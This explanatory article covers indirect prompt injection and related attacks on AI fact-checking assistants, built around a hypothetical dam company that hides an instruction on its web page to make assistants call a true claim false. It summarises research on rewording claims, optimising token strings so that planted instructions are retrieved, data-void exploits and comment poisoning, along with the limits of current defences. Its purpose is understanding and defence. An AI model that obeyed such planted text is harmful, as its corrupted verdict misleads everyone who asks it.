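# Hidden instructions in web pages and social media threads read by AI fact-checking assistants

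## How AI fact-checking assistants work and what a planted instruction is

An AI fact-checking assistant, or verification assistant, is a program that takes a claim, gathers text about it and returns a verdict with reasons. The verdict is usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". The program is built around a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Computer scientists have worked since about 2014 on automating what professional fact-checkers do. Newer assistants search the web or read a social media thread, and reason from what they find.

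Anyone can publish a web page or a reply, and some people who do have a stake in the verdict. A planted instruction is a command to the model, placed in a page or post, to do something or reach a particular conclusion. It differs from a planted falsehood, which is false information with no command in it. The instruction may be hidden from human visitors and addressed to any AI system that reads the page.

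### Three kinds of assistant

The most familiar AI fact-checking assistants are general chat assistants with web search, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. They differ a good deal in the sources they rely on. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared the sources that GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat cited when given 100 claims on five misinformation-prone topics. Perplexity's sources were the most credible, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics.

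The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several chatbots on false stories before and after it published articles debunking those stories. Beforehand, one chatbot backed a wrong answer with links to fake news articles. Afterwards, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used the new fact-check and correctly said that some AI-generated images of the Earth were not real, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. The verdict therefore depends heavily on what is on the web when the assistant looks.

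Researchers have also built pipelines specifically to check claims. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best, InFact and DEFAME. InFact won the 2024 challenge on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. It splits a claim into sub-questions, searches for evidence on each, and combines the partial answers into a verdict. DEFAME searches, reads, revises its queries and searches again over several rounds, without a fixed list of sub-questions. It is about as accurate as InFact and more efficient.

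Splitting a claim into narrower questions helps when many pages repeat a false story. A search for the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial may find only pages that repeat it. Searching for who first published the letter leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website. Some of these systems have already been used outside the laboratory. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes one that wrote 1,614 notes over three months for Community Notes, the programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts.

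The third kind, the summoned bot, answers in public when a user tags it. X users have been able to tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, since March 2025, when heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported the new option. A reader who doubts a post writes "@grok is this true?" in a reply, and the bot answers below it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured a median wait of 59 seconds. Perplexity's X account, @AskPerplexity, has offered the same service. Deepfake Watch's *Grok Your Facts?* reported that both bots seemed to draw on the web and on social media posts.

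On 12 March 2026, X restricted Grok's public replies to Premium and Premium+ subscribers, and free users who summoned the bot began receiving a notice saying so, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). Free users could still question Grok in its own tab, according to El Comercio's *Preguntar a Grok ahora es de pago*. The restriction may have loosened by October, since Wack and Warren describe it as applying at times of high demand.

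X also tightened its rules for bots that other companies run. Since February 2026, such a bot may reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted it, though enterprise customers are exempt (ASCII.jp, *X、プログラムによる自動返信を大幅制限 AIスパム急増で仕様変更*, 2026). A bot that answers only the person who tagged it appears to meet that condition, so accounts like Perplexity's should still be able to reply.

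### How much people use them, and how good the answers are

The best figures on use concern the summoned bots, because their exchanges with users are public. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) gave the first large count, and the preprint has since gone through several versions. In the September 2026 version, as Wack and Warren cite it, users asked Grok and Perplexity for a fact-check in English 1,555,275 times from February to September 2025, or roughly 6,400 times a day.

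Wack and Warren's data suggest that demand remained strong into the following year. Their 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four stock phrases, such as "is this true", included 47,899 replies. That implies a total of about 480,000 over the two months for those phrases alone.

Renault and his co-authors also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3, a model from early 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed among themselves (59.3%). This doesn't establish that the model is accurate, because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other in about two cases out of five, and raters can agree and still be wrong.

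The bot on X may also do worse than the model behind it. In the February 2026 draft, which used a smaller sample of posts, Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed through xAI's programming interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

Breaking news is harder to check because little reliable evidence exists in the first hours of an event, and whoever publishes early supplies much of what an assistant can retrieve. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analyzed about 130,000 posts for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) and found that users turned to Grok for news of the fighting and got inaccurate, conflicting answers.

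Readers take these verdicts seriously. The February draft includes a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 American participants, in which fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. The post often has no other correction. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample had a displayed Community Note, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

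### A check, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a social media post correctly says that the Northmere dam has failed its safety inspection. The company that operates the dam wants every assistant to return the verdict "false", which is labeled "refuted" in research pipelines.

The check begins when the assistant receives a claim. In a chat window, the user types it out. In a thread, the user may write only a tag and three words, so the bot has to read the post above to find the claim and judge it. A pipeline receives the claim as a line of text. In each case, the model has to work out exactly what it is checking, such as which inspection the claim refers to and when it took place.

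Next the model writes search queries. A chat assistant might search only for "Northmere dam inspection result". InFact would first write sub-questions (who inspected the dam, what the inspector concluded, whether the regulator has published anything since) and search on each of them. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes the typical arrangement as one language model call to write the queries, a search, and another call to reason over the results.

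Suppose the search for Northmere returns four items: the regulator's list of inspections, a local newspaper article, a page from the dam company's press office, and a forum thread where residents argue about the dam. Ordinary software fetches them and converts each one into text the model can process.

A research pipeline often works from a stored collection of documents instead. In the tests by He and colleagues, a separate program turns each document and the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The pipeline then keeps the five documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's in straight-line (Euclidean) distance. This distance measures how similar the subjects are but carries no information about who wrote a document or why, and the dam company's press page is as much about the inspection as the regulator's list is. Schlichtkrull notes that automated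 fact-checking has not traditionally included source criticism, or deciding which sources deserve trust.

The software now assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at once. It contains the rules set by the company that runs the assistant (on tone and citing sources, for example), the user's question, and the text of the four items, in that order. The model then writes its verdict and reasons. If the regulator's list records a failed inspection and the newspaper confirms it, the verdict should be "supported", with two sources.

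Suppose the dam company adds a sentence to its press page instructing AI systems to report the inspection claim as false. The company can hide this sentence from residents who open the page, because web pages can contain text that browsers do not display. The search engine still returns the page because the rest of it is about the inspection, and the software may well copy the added sentence into the context with the surrounding text. If the model follows the instruction, the user reads that the claim is false.

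The user would have little chance of noticing that a planted instruction had led the assistant to answer "false". In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. A verdict of "false" would not look unusual either, since Grok rated 40.0% of the 24,439 posts it answered about as true and 37.9% as false, with most of the rest mixed.

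### One stream of tokens

A model can mistake a sentence on a stranger's website for an order because all the text it reads reaches it in the same form. Software splits the whole context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model receives these numbers as one long sequence and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. The assistant's rules, the user's question and the dam company's press page are all tokens in that sequence.

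Developers place special tokens around the rules, the user's question and the retrieved text, and they train models to give the rules priority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the priority is learned behavior that may work on one page and fail on the next. The format itself doesn't prevent a model from following the sentence on the press page.

Databases had a similar problem, but programmers found a cleaner solution. A program can send a database its command and a visitor's input separately, so that the database treats the input as plain data even if the visitor has typed a command. The usual input to a language model has no separate channel for data. Schlichtkrull writes of "blurred lines between data and instruction" in systems that retrieve text.

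Stripping every command out of the retrieved text would remove information the checker needs, because honest pages are full of commands too. The dam regulator might post a notice asking readers to disregard last week's bulletin, which tells the checker that the bulletin has been withdrawn and should no longer be cited. The model has to use the notice as information without obeying it as an order, even though much of its training has taught it to follow instructions in text.

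### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Security researchers call this family of attacks prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the malicious instruction. Perez and Ribeiro described such attacks in 2022, and in many early examples users tried to make a chatbot break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction into material that the model will read while working for somebody else. The idea goes back to Greshake and colleagues (2023), whom Schlichtkrull credits with analyzing attacks that place instructions in web documents for an AI system to find. A planted instruction aimed at a fact-checking assistant is an indirect prompt injection meant to produce a particular verdict.

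For fact-checking, the most important difference is who gets misled. If a user tells a chat assistant to call the Northmere claim false, the answer misleads nobody else. The dam company's sentence can mislead every resident who asks, without the company ever using the assistant itself. The difference is slightly smaller with bots that people tag in a thread. The person who tags the bot counts as its user, but everyone in the thread can read the reply, so even a direct injection can deceive strangers.

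He and colleagues argue that semantic search in research pipelines will rarely retrieve a planted instruction, because it picks out text that resembles the query, and an order to output a certain verdict does not much resemble evidence about a dam. This seems right for a command that sits alone in a document. It applies less to the Northmere press page, where the command is inside a page that really is about the inspection, unless the pipeline cuts pages into short passages and ranks each one separately. It hardly applies to a post that a user summons a bot to check, because the bot reads that post without searching for it.

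## Why fact-checking assistants must read text written by interested parties

The dam company could influence the Northmere verdict because a fact-checking assistant has to read text that interested parties can write. The claim itself may come from someone who wants to mislead the assistant. If the claim is new, the evidence is in neither the model's training data nor any published fact-check, so the assistant has to search the open web or the thread. People with a stake in the verdict can post in both places, and they can address instructions to the assistant because a model can't reliably tell instructions from ordinary content.

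An assistant could limit how much text it reads from interested parties by judging the claim without reading anything else, answering from memory, consulting only earlier fact-checks, or using only a list of approved sources. Each restriction would keep out some planted text, but would also leave the assistant unable to check many of the claims people ask about.

### The wording of the claim

An attacker can place instructions in the claim being checked or in the evidence. The model always reads the claim, but it reads a piece of evidence only if a search returns it. In a thread, the claim is often the attacker's own post. In a chat window, an attacker controls the claim's wording only if the user copies it from somewhere.

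An assistant that read only the claim would see neither the dam company's press page nor the regulator's list. It could not tell from the sentence "the Northmere dam has failed its safety inspection" whether the dam had failed the inspection. Schlichtkrull points out that true and false claims generally look alike on the surface, citing research in which human experts did no better than chance at detecting deception. The assistant could catch a claim that contradicts itself, but not much else.

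It would still be open to attack, because wording alone can mislead a checker. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked fact-checking systems that search the web by changing only the wording of the claims. Their method aims to make each claim harder to check while keeping its meaning. Some rewordings disrupt the search with rare synonyms, irrelevant background, or descriptions in place of names. Others use double negatives and nested clauses to make the claim harder for the model to reason about. Others turn a simple fact into a chain, so the system must work out what the claim refers to before checking it. The dam company might post that "the structure holding back the valley's main reservoir has satisfied its assessors". Local people would understand this false claim, but it gives an assistant no name to search for.

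GPT-4o automatically rewords the claim, and a stand-in fact-checker (GPT-4o with web search) gives a verdict on the new version. Other components compare the verdicts, reject versions that change the claim's meaning, and decide whether to keep refining or change tactics. The process runs for up to ten rounds. The attacker then sends the finished claims to the target fact-checkers without knowing how they work internally.

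Ou and colleagues tested three such targets, DEFAME, HiSS and LEMMA, on 1,642 real-world claims. HiSS breaks a claim into smaller claims and verifies each through a series of questions. LEMMA writes several search queries and adds what it finds to the model's reasoning.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on reworded claims | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in (GPT-4o with search) | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% |
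| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |

The claims were almost evenly split between true and false, so guessing would score about 50%. LEMMA and DEFAME scored only slightly higher on the reworded claims. Cruder attacks, such as misspelling words or swapping in lookalike characters, succeeded at most 12.1% of the time.

These figures may overstate the danger for new claims. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in did well on the original wording partly because it could find published fact-checks containing the same claim. Rewording may work partly by making those fact-checks harder to find, but a new claim has none to find. The researchers also relaxed their test of whether a reworded claim kept its meaning for the final scoring, because fooling a system often required changing the meaning slightly. Human reviewers approved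 the borderline cases, but some verdicts counted as wrong may be fair for a slightly different claim.

None of these attacks relied on a planted instruction. Someone who writes the post can reword the claim and add an instruction as well.

### Memory and earlier fact-checks

An assistant that answered from memory would read no web pages and nothing in the thread except the claim itself. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

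Standard models answering from their training alone scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, even though many of the claims were years old. The scores are low partly because a model must match PolitiFact's exact rating, so "Mostly true" counts as wrong when PolitiFact said "True". The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably retain more facts from training. But no model's training can cover an inspection that took place after it ended, so a model relying on training alone should answer "not enough evidence" on Northmere.

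Declining to answer protects users from some false verdicts. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news in August 2024 and again a year later. Over that year, as the chatbots adopted web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%, and the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

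NewsGuard blames the rise in repeated falsehoods on the move to live search, although the models changed in other ways too. The same figures imply that correct debunks also rose, from about 51% to 65%. The rate of repeated falsehoods was still above 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten claims.

Models did much better with a database of earlier fact-checks. When DeVerna and colleagues gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles, macro F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. Professional fact-checkers wrote the underlying articles, so the dam company couldn't simply add a page of its own. But the database contained PolitiFact's verdict on every claim in the test, and the search placed the right article among the top six results 98% of the time. The result therefore shows how well models do when somebody has already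 published the answer. Schlichtkrull notes that researchers in automated fact-checking regard this as "cheating", because the answer may not exist when a claim first appears.

Many rumours are never fact-checked. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, looked for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that spread on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections, and found them for only 63 (47%). The median fact-check appeared four days after the rumour did, and on average 79% of the posts spreading a rumour appeared before its fact-check. Coverage also depended heavily on the subject. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being unable to vote.

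Even published fact-checks can be hard to find. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) reports that Google's fact-check search tool returned nothing for 842 of 1,000 false claims.

The tool can find a fact-check only if its publisher has added a tag, so some of the missing fact-checks may exist elsewhere. A US national election also gets far more attention from fact-checkers than most subjects, so a failed inspection at Northmere might never get a fact-check.

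### Approved sources

A list of approved sources can cover newer claims, because trusted sites publish new material every day. Such a list would also keep out many attackers. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes a realistic attacker who can publish pages on the open web but doesn't control government sites, university sites or Wikipedia. If the Northmere assistant read only the regulator's site and established newspapers, neither the company's press page nor the forum thread would enter its context.

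Interested parties often know the most about a claim, and how much an assistant misses by reading only approved sources depends on who publishes first. Suppose the regulator takes a week to update its list, and the first sign of the failed inspection is a forum post with a photograph of the official notice on the dam's gate. An assistant limited to approved sources would answer "not enough evidence" for a week while the evidence was public. It would also miss legitimate information on the company's press page, such as news that the dam had since passed a second inspection.

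An assistant restricted to a list of approved sites may be unable to read some of them, because reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to bar AI crawlers. Site owners do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the automated readers that should stay away. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). Some of these rules may apply only to crawlers that collect training data, so an assistant wouldn't necessarily lose access to 60% of reputable news sites.

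A list of sites also gives little information about who wrote a particular passage. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attack called WARP, in which the attacker adds text to a page that AI research agents already retrieve for many related questions, for example by commenting on a popular Reddit thread. The attacker needs no new website, so filtering out new domains doesn't help, as the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes. A stricter list could exclude every site where the public can write, but the assistant would then also lose access to the photograph of the notice. Whatever the list excludes, a bot that a user summons to check a post still has to read that post.

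### Getting planted text into the search results

Planted text does nothing unless a search returns it. He et al. doubted that semantic search would often return a planted instruction. Chang, Bao et al. (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that He et al. were right about instructions in plain form. They took 100 queries for each of 11 public document collections, and for every query they added a single document containing an instruction to give a fixed answer. The instruction on its own never reached the top five results.

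They then put a short string of tokens in front of the instruction, chosen only to make the search return it. The search in these tests ranks documents by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the embeddings of a document and a query point in the same direction. To reach the top five, the planted document has to satisfy

sim(query, string + instruction) > *s*₅

where *s*₅ is the similarity between the query and the fifth-best genuine document. The attacker can't see the collection and so doesn't know *s*₅. The best available approach is to make the left-hand side as large as possible.

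A program does this by trial and error. It generates 5,000 random strings, usually ten tokens long, joins each one to the instruction, and uses the embedding model to embed the result. It keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the strings and makes their tokens more likely to appear in the next batch. After 30 rounds, it outputs the best string it has found. The process takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model and costs as little as $0.21 per query.

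Strings of five to ten tokens put the planted document in the top five almost every time in seven of the 11 collections, including FEVER and SciFact, the two built for fact-checking. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens to reach success rates typically above 80%. Rephrasing the query reduced success by less than 10% in most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several phrasings could recover the loss.

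The attacker needs a good idea of what the assistant will search for and which embedding model it uses. A string tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against an OpenAI model. Chang and colleagues also didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to reorder the results. Their numbers therefore apply most directly to research pipelines with stored collections and don't measure how often the same attack would work on ChatGPT's web search.

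The study also tested whether models followed the attacker's instruction after retrieving it. Eleven openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families, gave the attacker's fixed answer nearly every time on most collections. GPT-4o, working as an email agent, did so in only 2% to 16% of trials, depending on how the researchers had prepared the text. The setups differed, so the gap may not be entirely due to the model.

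### Why obscure and breaking topics are easier to occupy

The planted document has to outrank only the fifth-best genuine one, which is easier when few genuine documents are relevant. Chang and colleagues call this corpus competition. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of only about 0.64, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a large collection of passages, the average was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 where it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference, as FEVER's 5.4 million documents offered no more protection than NFCorpus's 36,000.

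Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a data void. Some voids open when news breaks. After the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before official information was available, and searches for the town's name returned those claims. An attacker can also create a void by inventing a term and encouraging people to look it up.

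In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker could fill such gaps. They set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The chatbots used or cited the planted page in 31% of responses, or 42.3% when the researchers left out pages on new sites that search engines had to discover for themselves. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted material they used or cited, and asking sceptical questions reduced the attack's success only slightly.

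These pages carried misleading stories rather than instructions, and a page could appear in a response without changing its conclusion. The 31% therefore measures how often the pages got into responses, and the rate of wrong verdicts could be lower. Ou and colleagues focused on the claim partly because they thought attackers could rarely tamper with evidence when a system searches the open web. The 31% still weakens that reason, and on a topic with little coverage, an attacker may need only one page to tamper with the evidence.

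The BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how little work it can take to get a false claim into chatbots' answers. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had published an invented article about the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists on his little-visited personal website. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini then described him as a talented hot dog eater, and that the effort took about 20 minutes. Hardly anyone searches for that subject, so his article had almost no competition.

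Breaking news attracts far more readers, but for a few hours it can have just as little coverage. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found that 11 chatbots failed to debunk false claims 40% of the time, and noted that reliable information was often scarce or late. Ordinary search has the same weakness. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on the first page gave only false information.

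At Northmere, the void would last from the inspection until the regulator or the newspaper published the result. If the dam company published first, its press page might be the only page about the inspection, and it would rank first in the search results without any specially chosen string of tokens.

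## What it means for a verdict to be corrupted

The dam company's press page could lead an assistant to a wrong verdict, but assistants also make mistakes without interference. An assistant might call the Northmere claim false because it misread a date or confused two dams. To tell tampering from ordinary error, a tester has to compare the verdict with the one the same assistant would have given without the planted text.

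### Verdict integrity

Verdict integrity means that a verdict depends on the claim and the evidence, whatever anyone does to command or deceive the checker. For planted instructions, this comes down to an equation:

*V*(*c*, *E*) = *V*(*c*, *E* + *p*)

Here *V* is the assistant's verdict, *c* the claim, *E* the evidence and *p* the planted text. The equation should hold whenever *p* contains no evidence about *c*. At Northmere, *E* consists of the regulator's list, the newspaper article, the forum thread and the press page before the company added a sentence telling AI systems to report the claim as false. That sentence contains no information about the inspection, so the verdict should be "supported" with or without it.

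Researchers who work on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, have a similar goal. *RAISED* (2026) aims for a defended model to behave on text with an injection as the undefended model does on the clean text. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker add text but not alter or delete existing text, and doesn't count errors that the system makes without the injection.

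Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a tester has to run the assistant many times with and without the planted text and compare how often each verdict appears. If the planted text arrives as a new document, it may also push a genuine one out of the search results, so the tester should compare against the results the search would have returned without it. An assistant can pass this test without being accurate, for example by answering "refuted" to every claim.

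Whether *p* counts as evidence depends on the claim. If a user asks whether the dam company hid instructions to AI systems on its website, the planted sentence is the best evidence. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that a model should not obey instructions in retrieved text, but should still use them as data when the task requires it.

Even on the inspection claim, a careful checker might trust the press page less after finding the instruction, and become more confident that the dam failed its inspection. The instruction is a legitimate reason to doubt the company, so the equation is slightly too strict here. But the company's opponents could exploit that reasoning by planting an obvious instruction in a comment on its website, so the checker would also need to consider who wrote it.

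### When the planted text is false evidence

Suppose the company instead writes, falsely, that the dam passed its inspection. This sentence contains no command, but if it were true, the verdict should change. Schlichtkrull argues that an assistant has to be open to persuasion by what it reads, and that the hard part is identifying what should not persuade it.

The definition must therefore also require that when *p* is evidence, it affects the verdict only as much as is justified by who wrote it, what they stand to gain and whether anything independent confirms it.

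One way to apply this clause is to ask which source has the authority to settle the question. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) treat planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine, whether or not it is worded as a command. In one of their test cases, an AI agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 in the evidence, but the order record authorises $899.99, and the user has told the agent to go by the record. If the user had only asked why the buyer wanted a refund, the buyer would have been the right source, and a lie would have counted as ordinary misinformation.

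At Northmere, the company has authority over its own repair plans, but the regulator decides whether the dam passed. Many claims have no such authority to settle them. In all 90 cases that Zhang and colleagues kept, the user's request fixes the decision or names a record or procedure that settles it. Someone who writes "is this true?" under a post does neither. The assistant has to judge whose statements to treat as authoritative, and two reasonable checkers could disagree about whether a false statement had corrupted the verdict.

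### How a verdict can fail

In the Northmere case, the assistant should answer "supported" and cite the regulator's list and the newspaper. In the simplest failure, a reversal, it follows the planted sentence and answers "refuted".

The company might be nearly as happy with a verdict of "not enough evidence", because residents would then have no confirmation that the dam had failed. Such an answer might not look odd on X. Of the posts that Grok answered in Wack and Warren's sample, 20.0% got a mixed verdict, and Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1%. The second figure is probably too low, because an AI model coded the answers, and in a sample of 100 it counted one refusal where two human coders counted six or seven.

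The assistant can also give the right verdict but leave out a source. It might answer "supported" based on the newspaper alone, which the company could dismiss as hostile, and never mention the regulator's list. An instruction to disregard the list could cause this, and so could a defence that discards any page containing planted text. Under that defence, an instruction in a reader's comment below the newspaper article might make the assistant discard the whole article.

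An answer can also be corrupted when its verdict and sources are right but it adds a smear or a link. It might say that the inspector is under investigation for bribery, or direct residents to the company's website for "the full facts". A test that compared only the labels would miss these additions, as well as any omitted source, so *V* has to include the reasons, sources and links as well as the label.

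Gong and colleagues tested attacks that change a legitimate answer only slightly. In their example, an assistant writes a workshop announcement from planning notes. One attack changes the starting time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., and another leaves the announcement accurate but adds the organiser's private phone number.

They ran such attacks against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and allowed three attempts per task. Attacks that sought a fixed output regardless of the task succeeded on 3.2% of the language tasks, compared with 36.7% for attacks that sought a wrong answer and 18.4% for attacks that sought something harmful.

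The AI model that wrote these attacks had seen the task and a correct answer, which most attackers wouldn't have. But a dam company, for example, can easily guess what residents will ask, and a false verdict looks like a true one. A model's resistance to commands unrelated to the user's question is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts are safe.

Finally, different readers may get different answers. A sentence hidden in the page's code would reach an assistant that reads the code but not one that works from a screenshot, and an attacker could also aim instructions at particular users. Two readers who compared answers would not know that either had been tampered with, because assistants often disagree anyway. In the February draft by Renault and colleagues, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. Wack and Warren's figures imply that Grok called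 233 posts true in one reply and false in another.

### Why limits on actions don't protect a verdict

Much of the work on prompt injection aims to stop agents from doing damage, such as forwarding private emails or making payments. A common approach assumes that some attacks will succeed and limits what a misled agent can do. This works poorly for fact-checking, because a corrupted verdict does harm when someone believes it, even though the assistant calls no harmful tool and leaks no data.

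Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until prompt injection can be reliably detected, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. A chat assistant checking the Northmere claim needs only the first. A bot that replies in public has the first and the third, which the rule allows. Either could comply with the rule and still give residents the verdict that the dam company wrote. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" that the rule doesn't cover.

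OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar approach for ChatGPT. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). OpenAI guards the sinks. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a safeguard called Safe Url asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. The Northmere press page is a source, but a false verdict goes only to the person who asked for it, so Safe Url would not stop it. Safe Url would probably also allow a plain link to the company's website, since the link would contain no private information.

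Even when an agent calls tools, checking the calls may not help if the attack stays within the task. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that checks each call against a policy. Attacks still succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% without any defence, because the agents generally used the expected tools but entered the wrong values. In the refund case, the agent is supposed to issue a refund, and only the amount is wrong.

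Meta's ranking of the harms is reasonable for a single incident, since a stolen inbox is usually worse than one wrong sentence. But people living below a failed dam might use that sentence to decide whether to leave, and one page can affect everyone who asks the assistant.

### Whether readers would notice

If safeguards miss a corrupted verdict, the reader is the last check, and Grok's answers often give readers little they can verify. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests, which yielded 30,390 answers for their final sample. Only 30.4% of those answers identified a source, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. These sourcing figures are approximate because an AI model coded the answers and the researchers had people check only its coding of the verdicts.

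They may also make the answers look easier to check than they are. An answer counted as sourced if it named an outlet or institution, so citing the dam company's press office would have been enough.

Readers would rarely be able to tell from the verdict alone that it had been tampered with. Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok judges a claim true when users ask it for a fact-check, and the median answer was between 45% and 54%. People who expect Grok to judge about half of these claims true would have little reason to be surprised by a verdict of "false".

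Wack and Warren did not observe whether users believed Grok, but experiments suggest that wrong verdicts change minds. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot with live web search about each headline, and then rated that headline again. The chatbots were right most of the time, but participants' ratings also shifted in response to their mistakes.

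| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, study 1 | Average change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A reversed verdict at Northmere would call a true claim false. For true claims, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. The participants had better means of checking than most Grok users. Nearly all the chatbots' first answers cited sources, and participants could open a panel showing the searches and ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. Citing sources may therefore not be enough for readers to spot a wrong answer.

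These were ordinary mistakes rather than planted ones, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. The chatbots may have made their mistakes on headlines that people already found hard to judge, which could have made participants easier to sway. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

An earlier experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found the same problem with an older model. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labeled them false. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, reports that ChatGPT labeled 20% of the true headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on another 65%.

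The two sets of experiments produced conflicting results on the effect of an inconclusive answer. DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed dubious headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them, whereas a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both of the newer studies. For true headlines, the two newer studies found opposite effects. Changing the verdict to "not enough evidence" would deny Northmere's residents a confirmation, but it's unclear whether it would also make them doubt that the dam had failed.

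### How many verdicts an attack could corrupt

The expected number of corrupted verdicts is the number of checks, multiplied by the share that encounter planted text, multiplied by the share of those in which the model obeys. Suppose that assistants run 100,000 checks, 2% of them encounter planted text, and the model obeys in 1% of those:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 20

These rates are only illustrative (a later section covers measured compliance rates), and 2% may be much too high. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found planted instructions on 11,700 pages after analyzing 1.2 billion URLs, or about one in 100,000. The rate could be higher among the pages a fact-checking assistant reads, because they discuss a disputed claim and somebody is more likely to have a reason to plant an instruction there.

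Twenty bad verdicts caused by an attack would barely change an assistant's overall accuracy. An assistant that got 10% of 100,000 checks wrong without any interference would make 10,000 mistakes, and the attack would lower its accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

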